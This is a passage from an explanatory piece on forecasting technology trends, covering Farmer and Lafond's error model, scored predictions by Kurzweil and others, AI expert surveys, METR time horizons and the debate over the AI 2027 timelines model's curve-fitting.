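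Their model is a random walk. In each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, μ, plus a random shock of typical size K. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of K², is then

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The term τ arises because shocks accumulate, since a lucky year lowers the cost permanently. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. An error in the slope puts the forecast twice as far off after twice as many years, so the squared error is four times as large. The fraction in front accounts for the need to estimate K as well. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead, 60 for ten and 200 for twenty. With 16 years of data, the twenty-year figure falls to 52.

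Actual squared errors grew with time about this way but were roughly twice as large, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond got a close match after adding one constant for this effect. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

The formula also shows how precisely a trend can date the crossing of a threshold. Dividing the error in the forecast cost by the yearly rate of improvement gives the error in the date. For solar panels, whose costs fell by about 10 per cent a year with yearly shocks of about 15 per cent, the corrected formula gives a standard error of roughly seven years on a threshold ten years ahead. For transistors, which improved much faster, it is a little over two years. These errors apply to ordinary trends that continue, and a forecast of when a trend will end must be less certain.

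For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond's median forecast implied a price of about 15 cents a watt in 2030, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 5 per cent chance that the price would not fall. By late 2024, Chinese factories were already selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, partly because of a glut. Adjusted for inflation, that price is close to the bottom of the forecast's 95 per cent range for 2024.

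Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. This makes the method look more accurate, because a forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. The tests also cover production costs, which are easier to extrapolate than inventions. Over longer periods, computing has improved faster than exponentially, so Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of up to about fifty years.

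The same group later applied similar tests to other curves. In *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) predicted the costs of 51 products from accumulated production, with reasonable success. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) did the same for S-curves of adoption. Their 90 per cent range for the world's solar power in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold difference.

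### Scoring lists of inventions

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. Those about computers and communications did much better, with about 80 per cent correct. Steadily falling costs in these fields allowed more people to innovate, which kept the trends going.

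Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) that quantitative forecasts were more accurate about dates than those based on judgement, and that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts, however, were better at foreseeing whether something would happen, and had the largest number of predictions that eventually came true. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

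Forecasters' accuracy scores depend heavily on who assigns them. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil, who bases much of his forecasting on computing trends, with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. Luu checked the same list and got 7 per cent. He also gave low scores to other well-known futurists, including Patrick Dixon (10 per cent) and the physicist Michio Kaku (3 per cent). The forecasters he rated most highly knew their subjects in depth and learned from their mistakes, but he had picked them from memory because he already thought their records were good.

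## Years named for the technological singularity

To date the technological singularity, forecasters choose an amount of computing they think would be decisive, usually the capacity of one human brain or of all human brains together. They then extend the trend in computing prices to find the year when that amount will become affordable. Ray Kurzweil got his date of 2045 this way.

### Reading a year off a threshold

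If the computing power that $1,000 buys grows exponentially, the wait until it reaches a threshold is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. Suppose that $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ calculations per second and that this doubles every 16 months. Kurzweil's usual figure for a human brain is 10¹⁶, which is a hundred times as much, so $1,000 would buy that much after 6.6 doublings, or about nine years. With his most cautious figure, 10¹⁹, the wait is 22 years. A thousandfold difference in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by only 13 years. The doubling time matters more, especially for distant thresholds. If it is two years, the waits become 13 and 33 years.

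This gives a date only for the hardware. A forecaster must also argue that someone will have written the software by then and that machines of this size would transform human life.

### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compares the computing power the world buys in a year with the capacity of all living human brains. The table follows a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Computing power is in calculations per second.

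| Quantity | Kurzweil's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on computing, about 2005 | Over $10¹¹ | Actual spending, rounded |
| Yearly spending on computing, 2030 | $10¹² | Assumed |
| Computing power per $1,000, early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | Extrapolated from measured prices |
| Computing power bought per year, early 2030s | 10²⁶ | 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ |
| One human brain | 10¹⁶ | Estimated |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ people |
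| Computing power per $1,000, mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | Extrapolated from measured prices |
| Computing power bought per year, mid-2040s | 10³⁵ | 10⁹ × 10²⁶ |
| Multiple of all human brains that counts as the Singularity | 10⁹ | Chosen |

Only the 2005 spending and the past prices behind the extrapolations were measured. The billionfold multiple has the least support. Kurzweil ruled out the early 2030s, when machines bought in one year would equal all human brains, because this would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts accepts that the billionfold multiple might set an upper limit on when something disruptive should have happened, but finds it unclear why the disruption would not come in the 2030s.

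The page also points out that Kurzweil counts the computers bought in a year instead of all those in use. This hardly affects the date, since computers last only a few years. A more serious problem is that machines can have some advantages over people, such as accurate memory, without being better overall.

Kurzweil's extrapolation requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. He expected such speed because he thought the doubling time was shrinking. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), a review of his own forecasts, he described the growth of computing per dollar as "doubly exponential" and said it had held steady for 110 years.

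A doubly exponential curve accelerates but stays finite in every year, so Kurzweil's 2045 is not a critical time like von Foerster's 2026. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was thinking of a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past from outside, and not a point of infinity.

### What the 2024 book kept

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 and wrote that "we have kept on schedule". His main evidence was that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005.

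This increase is too slow for the 2045 date. A factor of 11,200 over 18 years is about 13.5 doublings, or one every 16 months. Starting from Kurzweil's 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2032, thirty more doublings at that pace would take forty years, until about 2072. The 2045 date requires doublings three times as fast. The 2024 book also describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential rather than doubly exponential growth.

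Kurzweil's assumption about spending in 2030 was cautious, since the world was already spending more than a trillion dollars a year on computers, servers and phones by 2025. But higher spending can make up only a little of the difference, because even ten times as much would bring the threshold only about four years closer at the recent pace.

The description of the Singularity changed too. In 2005 it meant the year when people would create intelligence equal to a billion times that of all humanity. The introduction to the 2024 book describes it as a merger with AI that gives people millions of times the computing power of their own brains. These are different thresholds, and there is no obvious reason for both to be reached in the same year.

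### Whether software would keep up

Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that hardware was not enough and expected the software to come from studying the brain. By his account, the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of brain data were both doubling every year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges would take it for a person.

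Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disagreed. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would require "a massive acceleration" in the scientific understanding of the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their argument into three possible routes to the software:

- Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail. But discoveries come irregularly, and each level of the brain that scientists understand reveals a more complicated one beneath it, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity break".
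- Engineers could copy a brain from a scan. But they would still need to know how its parts behave, and a scan does not show that.
- Programmers could build something equivalent from scratch. But AI research seemed far from this in 2011 and did not appear to be improving exponentially.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer critics who thought software had stopped improving. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the genome that specifies it compresses to only about 50 million bytes. He gave examples of problems on which better algorithms had saved more time than faster computers had.

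The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions can produce something that takes scientists a very long time to understand. An embryo's development also depends heavily on its environment. But Allen and Greaves did not measure how fast the science was moving, so they could not show that it would fall short by 2045. AI Impacts makes this criticism of Allen, and also faults Kurzweil for never comparing the speed of software progress with that of hardware.

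Researchers later built the software mainly from scratch, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and images. Kurzweil was wrong to expect it to come from brain scans, but he was right that abundant computing would help produce it, since training these networks requires so much computation. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone does not produce intelligence, but they were too pessimistic about AI research.

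Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a $20,000 bet on the 2029 forecast. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so it is still open.

### Earlier dates and how they stand

| Forecaster | Forecast | Method | Standing in December 2026 |
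|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2001 | Judgement | Missed |
| Ray Solomonoff, 1985 | Unlimited capability about eight years after machines take over computer research | Shrinking doubling times | Condition not yet met |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Hardware equal to a brain in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030 | Threshold | Hardware arrived early, without human-level intelligence |
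| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Hardware trends and judgement | Four years left |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | Hardware equal to a brain in 2021, then runaway improvement | Threshold and shrinking doubling times | Missed |

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking wartime codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. He argued that, since designing machines is such an activity, the machine would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The argument does not depend on a date, and the date he gave was a guess. No machine met his definition by the end of 2026, although some were far better than most people at mathematics and programming.

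Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI theory, put numbers to Good's idea. If machines as capable as the whole community of computer scientists take four years to double their own speed, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings converge, as on a hyperbola, on a date eight years after the machines first exist. Solomonoff called such a date the "infinity point".

Yudkowsky, then 17 and later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, combined this series with a threshold, the speed of the human brain. In the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he estimated from the trend in computer speeds that computers would reach it in 2021. Starting then, his series had a first doubling time of two years and a total of four, which would put the infinity point in 2025. He later disowned the essay.

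Both series depend on research speeding up as much as the computers do. Faster machines could design a chip more quickly, but building a factory and testing the chip would still take months or years. If every doubling takes at least some minimum time, the infinity point disappears, as it did when Roodman gave his model realistic time steps.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a robot needs to do the work of a retina and scaled it up to the size of the brain, which gave a threshold of about 10¹³ calculations per second. In 2003, seven years earlier than he had forecast, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of roughly that speed for about $5 million. By 2017, a graphics card of similar speed cost about $700, more than a decade ahead of his forecast.

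Neither machine could think like a person. Moravec had expected software to follow once researchers had powerful enough computers, and in *Robot* (1999) he forecast human-level machine intelligence for about 2040. By then he had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. A forecaster can extrapolate computer prices well, as Moravec did, and still learn little about when machines will match people.

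Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes besides AI, including computer networks and direct links between brains and machines. In the same essay, he said that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, which meant by 2023. Of the forecasts in this section, only his 2030 limit is a fixed closing date for superhuman intelligence that has not yet passed.

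### Scoring Kurzweil's earlier forecasts

No one can yet score Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, but he also made many forecasts for earlier years. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, and people who have graded its predictions disagree widely about how accurate they were.

| Year described | Grader | Statements | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|---|
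| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| 2009 | Second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% |

The volunteer scores for 2009 come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the book's forecasts into separate statements and recruited nine volunteers online to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. He gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have graded the same part of the book. The volunteers could not decide on slightly more than a tenth of the statements. The journalist Alex Knapp reviewed the forecasts for 2009 in *Forbes* and also found most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

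Part of the disagreement comes from how graders count. Kurzweil himself counted 108 predictions in the book in January 2010 and 147 in the same book that October. Splitting a forecast into parts generally raises the score. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, a grader who counts them separately will expect a score of 70 per cent, while one who requires all three to be right will expect 34 per cent. Splitting also gives separate credit for easy claims. Kurzweil forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and one of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true.

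Graders also disagreed about what Kurzweil's words meant. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and counted this as correct because makers of image sensors and some other devices stacked their circuits vertically. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, called this simply wrong in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He cited a market survey that expected such chips to reach only about 6 per cent of the non-memory chip market by 2015. Kurzweil also counted his prediction about displays that project images onto the eye as correct, because he had said only that they would exist, not that they would be common.

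Kurzweil also counted 12 forecasts that were a few years off as "essentially correct", arguing that he had predicted for decades and not for exact years. This is a fair reading of a book that describes the world at ten-year intervals. But these 12 account for only 8 of the 86 percentage points in his score, so most of the gap between his score and Armstrong's must come from counting and interpretation.

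IEEE Spectrum's article makes the broader complaint that many of the forecasts have so many loopholes that they can hardly be wrong. In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant that small devices would take over many of their functions, this was already happening when he spoke, and if he meant it literally, he was wrong. The volunteers were not neutral either. Some may not have known about new products that Kurzweil had seen, and vague wording probably lowered the scores they gave him as much as it raised the scores he gave himself.

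The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent were true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. Graders agreed perfectly on only five statements, all of them false and most about virtual reality, such as the forecast of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. They gave high marks to a forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and that privacy would remain a major political issue.

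Many of the missed forecasts were too early rather than completely wrong. Live captions and machine translation of conversations, for example, had become practical only shortly before 2019. If Kurzweil's forecasts run about ten years early, most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he expects, they should come true around 2039. The same doubling would move his forecast of 2045, made forty years ahead, to 2085.

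The scores are weaker evidence about the technological singularity than either side tends to assume. Neither a correct forecast about portable computers nor a failed one about virtual reality tests the billionfold threshold. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what chance would be for such varied statements. Comparing Kurzweil with others who made forecasts in 1999 would be more informative.

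### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Before Armstrong graded Kurzweil's predictions, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined dated predictions of human-level AI. It drew on a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

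The predictions often differed by fifty years. The authors found this unsurprising, because people develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received such feedback. They also distinguished progress that takes steady work, which project managers can often schedule, from progress that depends on a new insight. Many forecasters had extrapolated hardware trends without showing that no new insight was needed.

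The most common predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. Only about a third of all the predictions fell in this range, including 21 of the 62 classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and late enough that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala themselves called the evidence weak.

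Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kelly had named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

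Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is partly circular, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excluded recent predictions of AI in thirty or fifty years.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts later noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained opinion. That column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the sizes of the two groups in the paper. The supposed non-experts therefore included experts who had used a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala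 accepted the correction.

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation and found that researchers working on human-level AI expected it considerably earlier than other AI researchers did, while people outside both AI and futurism expected it later still. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it, so the earlier dates do not show that the first group knew more. The predictions still cluster however the forecasters are classified, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years ahead.

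### How surveys and Metaculus have moved

Surveys avoid one weakness of that collection, which contains only people who chose to publish a date. In 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The corresponding date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT.

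The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116; the year before, the date had been 2164. The 2116 date is 69 years later than the one for machines that can do every task better than people, even though such machines could presumably do every job. The wording of the question changed the date more than a year of rapid progress did.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and update it at any time. One question on the site is when a "weakly general" AI will exist, defined as a single system that passes a Turing test, does well on two written tests and learns an old video game. At the end of 2023 the median forecast was about 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, so the expected arrival was hardly any closer than it had been two and a half years earlier.

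A harder question, about the first general AI system, also requires the system to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test. Its median forecast moved from the 2050s in early 2022 to the early 2030s in 2023. The median was about 2031 in late 2024, about 2033 in early 2026, and October 2032 in July. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, which many critics considered wildly optimistic when he made it, now falls between the medians for the two questions.

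Both questions require one system to meet every condition, so the date depends on whichever condition is met last. A model that excels at mathematics does not count if nobody has connected it to a robot or tested it on the video game. The later dates therefore do not necessarily mean that forecasters thought AI was progressing more slowly.

Professional panels still give much later dates. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute warned that recent test results suggested the typical expert was substantially underestimating progress.

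## End dates drawn from current AI measurements

Surveys and forecasting websites collect opinions about when machines will match people. Since 2025, forecasters have also had a measurement to extrapolate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be before a model usually fails at it. This "time horizon" has grown at least exponentially since 2019, and some of the curves forecasters have fitted to it become infinite around 2030.

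### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. The METR team timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, which in outline is

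chance of success = 1/(1 + (L/H)^b).

Here L is the length of the task, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, since the chance of success is one half when L equals H.

The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued and the results carried over to real work, within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

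Toby Ord examines this measure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He thinks the clear trend suggests that METR is measuring something real, but notes that a computer could score every task, which suits the way companies train AI. Outside the collection, AI still fails at some tasks that take people moments and can quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time.

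He also asks whether a model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time should be about a third of its ordinary horizon. In METR's figures, it is nearer a fifth, so any date based on 80 per cent reliability falls more than two doublings later than one based on the ordinary horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, except for a kink in the relationship between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls in that range, so the early part of the trend is less certain than it looks.

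METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with an improved set of 228. The table shows the time horizon's doubling time by task set and starting year.

| Models released since | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure since 2019 on the new tasks uses old results for the three earliest models. In the new version, GPT-5's horizon is 55 per cent longer and one GPT-4 model's is 57 per cent shorter, which makes the recent trend steeper. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part of them to new testing software.

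The doubling time gets shorter as the starting year gets later, as it would if growth were accelerating, which can lead to an end date. But it would also get shorter if growth had switched once, around 2024, from one exponential to a faster one, and exponential growth has no end date.

### Dates from the exponential trend

A forecaster who assumes exponential growth has to choose a threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, extends METR's trend to horizons of a working day, week, month and year. The next table shows a similar calculation for the working week, month and year, starting from the 320-minute horizon that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

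| Horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | August 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | December 2028 | June 2030 |

Changing the trend's starting year moves the last date by two and a half years. The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranges from 170 to 729 minutes. That is a span of about two doublings, which take about six months on the fastest trend and more than a year on the slowest.

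Early in 2026, the slowest trend already looked too slow. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that their own forecasts from a month earlier now seemed much too conservative. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

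### A horizon that becomes infinite after 45 months

The best-known end date for the time horizon comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027. The calculations behind the scenario are in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when a company will build a "superhuman coder". The paper defines this as a system that can do any coding task in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, but thirty times faster and in far more copies than there are human engineers.

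The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It begins in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance to exponential growth, 45 per cent to accelerating growth and 10 per cent to slowing growth. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50, 40 and 10 per cent.

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total:

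4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + 3.28 + ... = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about December 2028. If each doubling took only 5 per cent less time than the one before, the doublings would take 90 months in total and the date would be September 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months for the first doubling time. With the 10 per cent reduction, that range alone gives end dates from April 2027 to September 2032.

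As an equation, the curve is

H = H₀/(1 − αt/T)^k, with k = ln 2/(−ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. This is the doomsday equation with a different exponent. Von Foerster's k was 0.99, and here it is 6.6. With such a large exponent, the horizon passes through many doublings long before the critical time, and early on the curve is hard to tell from an exponential.

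The forecast uses the curve only until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic set this horizon at a month and a half of work, about ten doublings away. Those doublings take 45 months on the exponential curve and 29 on the accelerating one. Lifland set it at ten years of work because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real projects. Reaching that takes 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the accelerating one, so the choice of curve makes a difference of 36 months for Lifland, compared with 16 for Jurkovic. The model then adjusts these times for cost and for AI's help with AI research.

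### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its first objection is that the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast, since the formula T/α does not contain it. One reader reran the forecast with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. On the accelerating curve, the 36 extra doublings add about eight months to the time to reach a ten-year horizon.

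AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as machines become more capable, a machine with a horizon of nanoseconds would also have a much longer doubling time, and the whole curve would shift to later years. This is a fair defence of the equation, but the end date still depends entirely on two numbers, and the original model gave no range for one of them, the 10 per cent.

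titotal also showed how little the data say about the shape of the curve. A version of the accelerating curve fitted to METR's 11 data points becomes infinite by 2030. Another curve, with a squared term in the exponent, fits about equally well and gives a horizon of only a few months for that year. Both have three constants and both accelerate, but the second has no end date.

The next table shows six curves that titotal considered defensible given METR's data, without endorsing any of them. It gives the dates when each curve reaches the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

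| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Accelerating, with no end date | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

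No company had announced a superhuman coder by October 2026, so at least the first curve was too fast. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the project's own blog.

The most damaging discovery was a mistake in the code. To account for AI speeding up research, the model multiplied the pace of progress by a factor that rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it made progress about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent.

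The extra speed, the part of the factor above 1, was supposed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code applied the growth to the whole factor instead, so the factor was 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. Correcting the error made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

### Whether a horizon can be infinite

Unlike a population, a time horizon can be infinite, because it is defined by success rates. A model's horizon is infinite if its chance of success never falls below the required level, however long the task. METR's researchers pointed out that a machine able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon by definition. If anyone builds such a machine, the trend must become faster than exponential at some point before then.

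titotal found this unconvincing, since a task that takes a person infinitely long is not a task anyone can set. The AI Futures Project replied that the machine only has to match people at every length that people can manage. It also gave a second argument. Long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a machine that has learned to manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one.

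Ord's half-life model, by contrast, implies a finite horizon if a machine has any fixed chance per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from, because its success rate then falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The horizon can be infinite only if the machine corrects its mistakes well enough for the success rate to level off. People do this in long projects, so a machine may learn to do it too.

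But even a sound argument for an infinite horizon does not give a date, because growth could stay exponential for decades and become faster than exponential only at the end. The fixed 10 per cent reduction is a separate assumption, and Lifland's own intuitions did not support a single figure. His estimates implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less effort than the last when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 30 per cent less when he compared weeks with years. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the end date would be 64 months away at 7 per cent and 15 months away at 30 per cent.

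The accelerating curve also requires very fast progress well before the end date. The sixteenth doubling, close to Lifland's threshold, takes less than a month. Ord raises this difficulty with divergent growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

### Revisions and grades

Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder, based on the METR trend, was originally August 2027. A revision in May 2025 moved it to February 2029, mainly by allowing for diminishing returns to research. By December, when the AI Futures Project replied to titotal, the combined corrections had moved it to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30.

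AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released the same month, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, chiefly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would help before that point. The horizon still accelerates in the new model. In the median case, each doubling is 8 per cent easier than the last, measured by the computing power and better methods it requires instead of by calendar time. The horizon now becomes infinite at a certain level of these inputs, and the date depends on how fast they grow.

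Fitted end dates for population and world output moved later as new data came in. The AI Futures Project's forecast also moved later, but mostly because the group corrected its model. It wrote that its improvements to the model had changed its views more than the evidence of 2025 had.

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which compared 15 of the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025 and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

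The scores behind the single figure vary a lot. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category; averaging the predictions individually would have given 75 per cent. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the score was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how much AI was helping at all. The grader added that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The AI Futures Project noted that the cutoff excluded the models released early in 2026.

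### Hyperbolas fitted to AI data

Others have directly fitted curves that have an end date. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* applied a power law from physics to the time horizon and claimed that it fitted better than an exponential. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*, found a serious error in the comparison. The original author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their errors on the horizons. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because the largest horizons dominate that test and fitting to logarithms gives them no extra weight. With both curves fitted the same way, the exponential had a total error of 0.107 and the hyperbola 0.141.

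In February 2026 the blogger Cam Pedersen tried five series at once in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious exercise with a countdown to the millisecond. The series were scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test for AI; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the gaps between major releases; the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each trial date, he fitted the hyperbola

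y = k/(t_s − t) + c

to every series, with separate constants k and c but the same end date, t_s.

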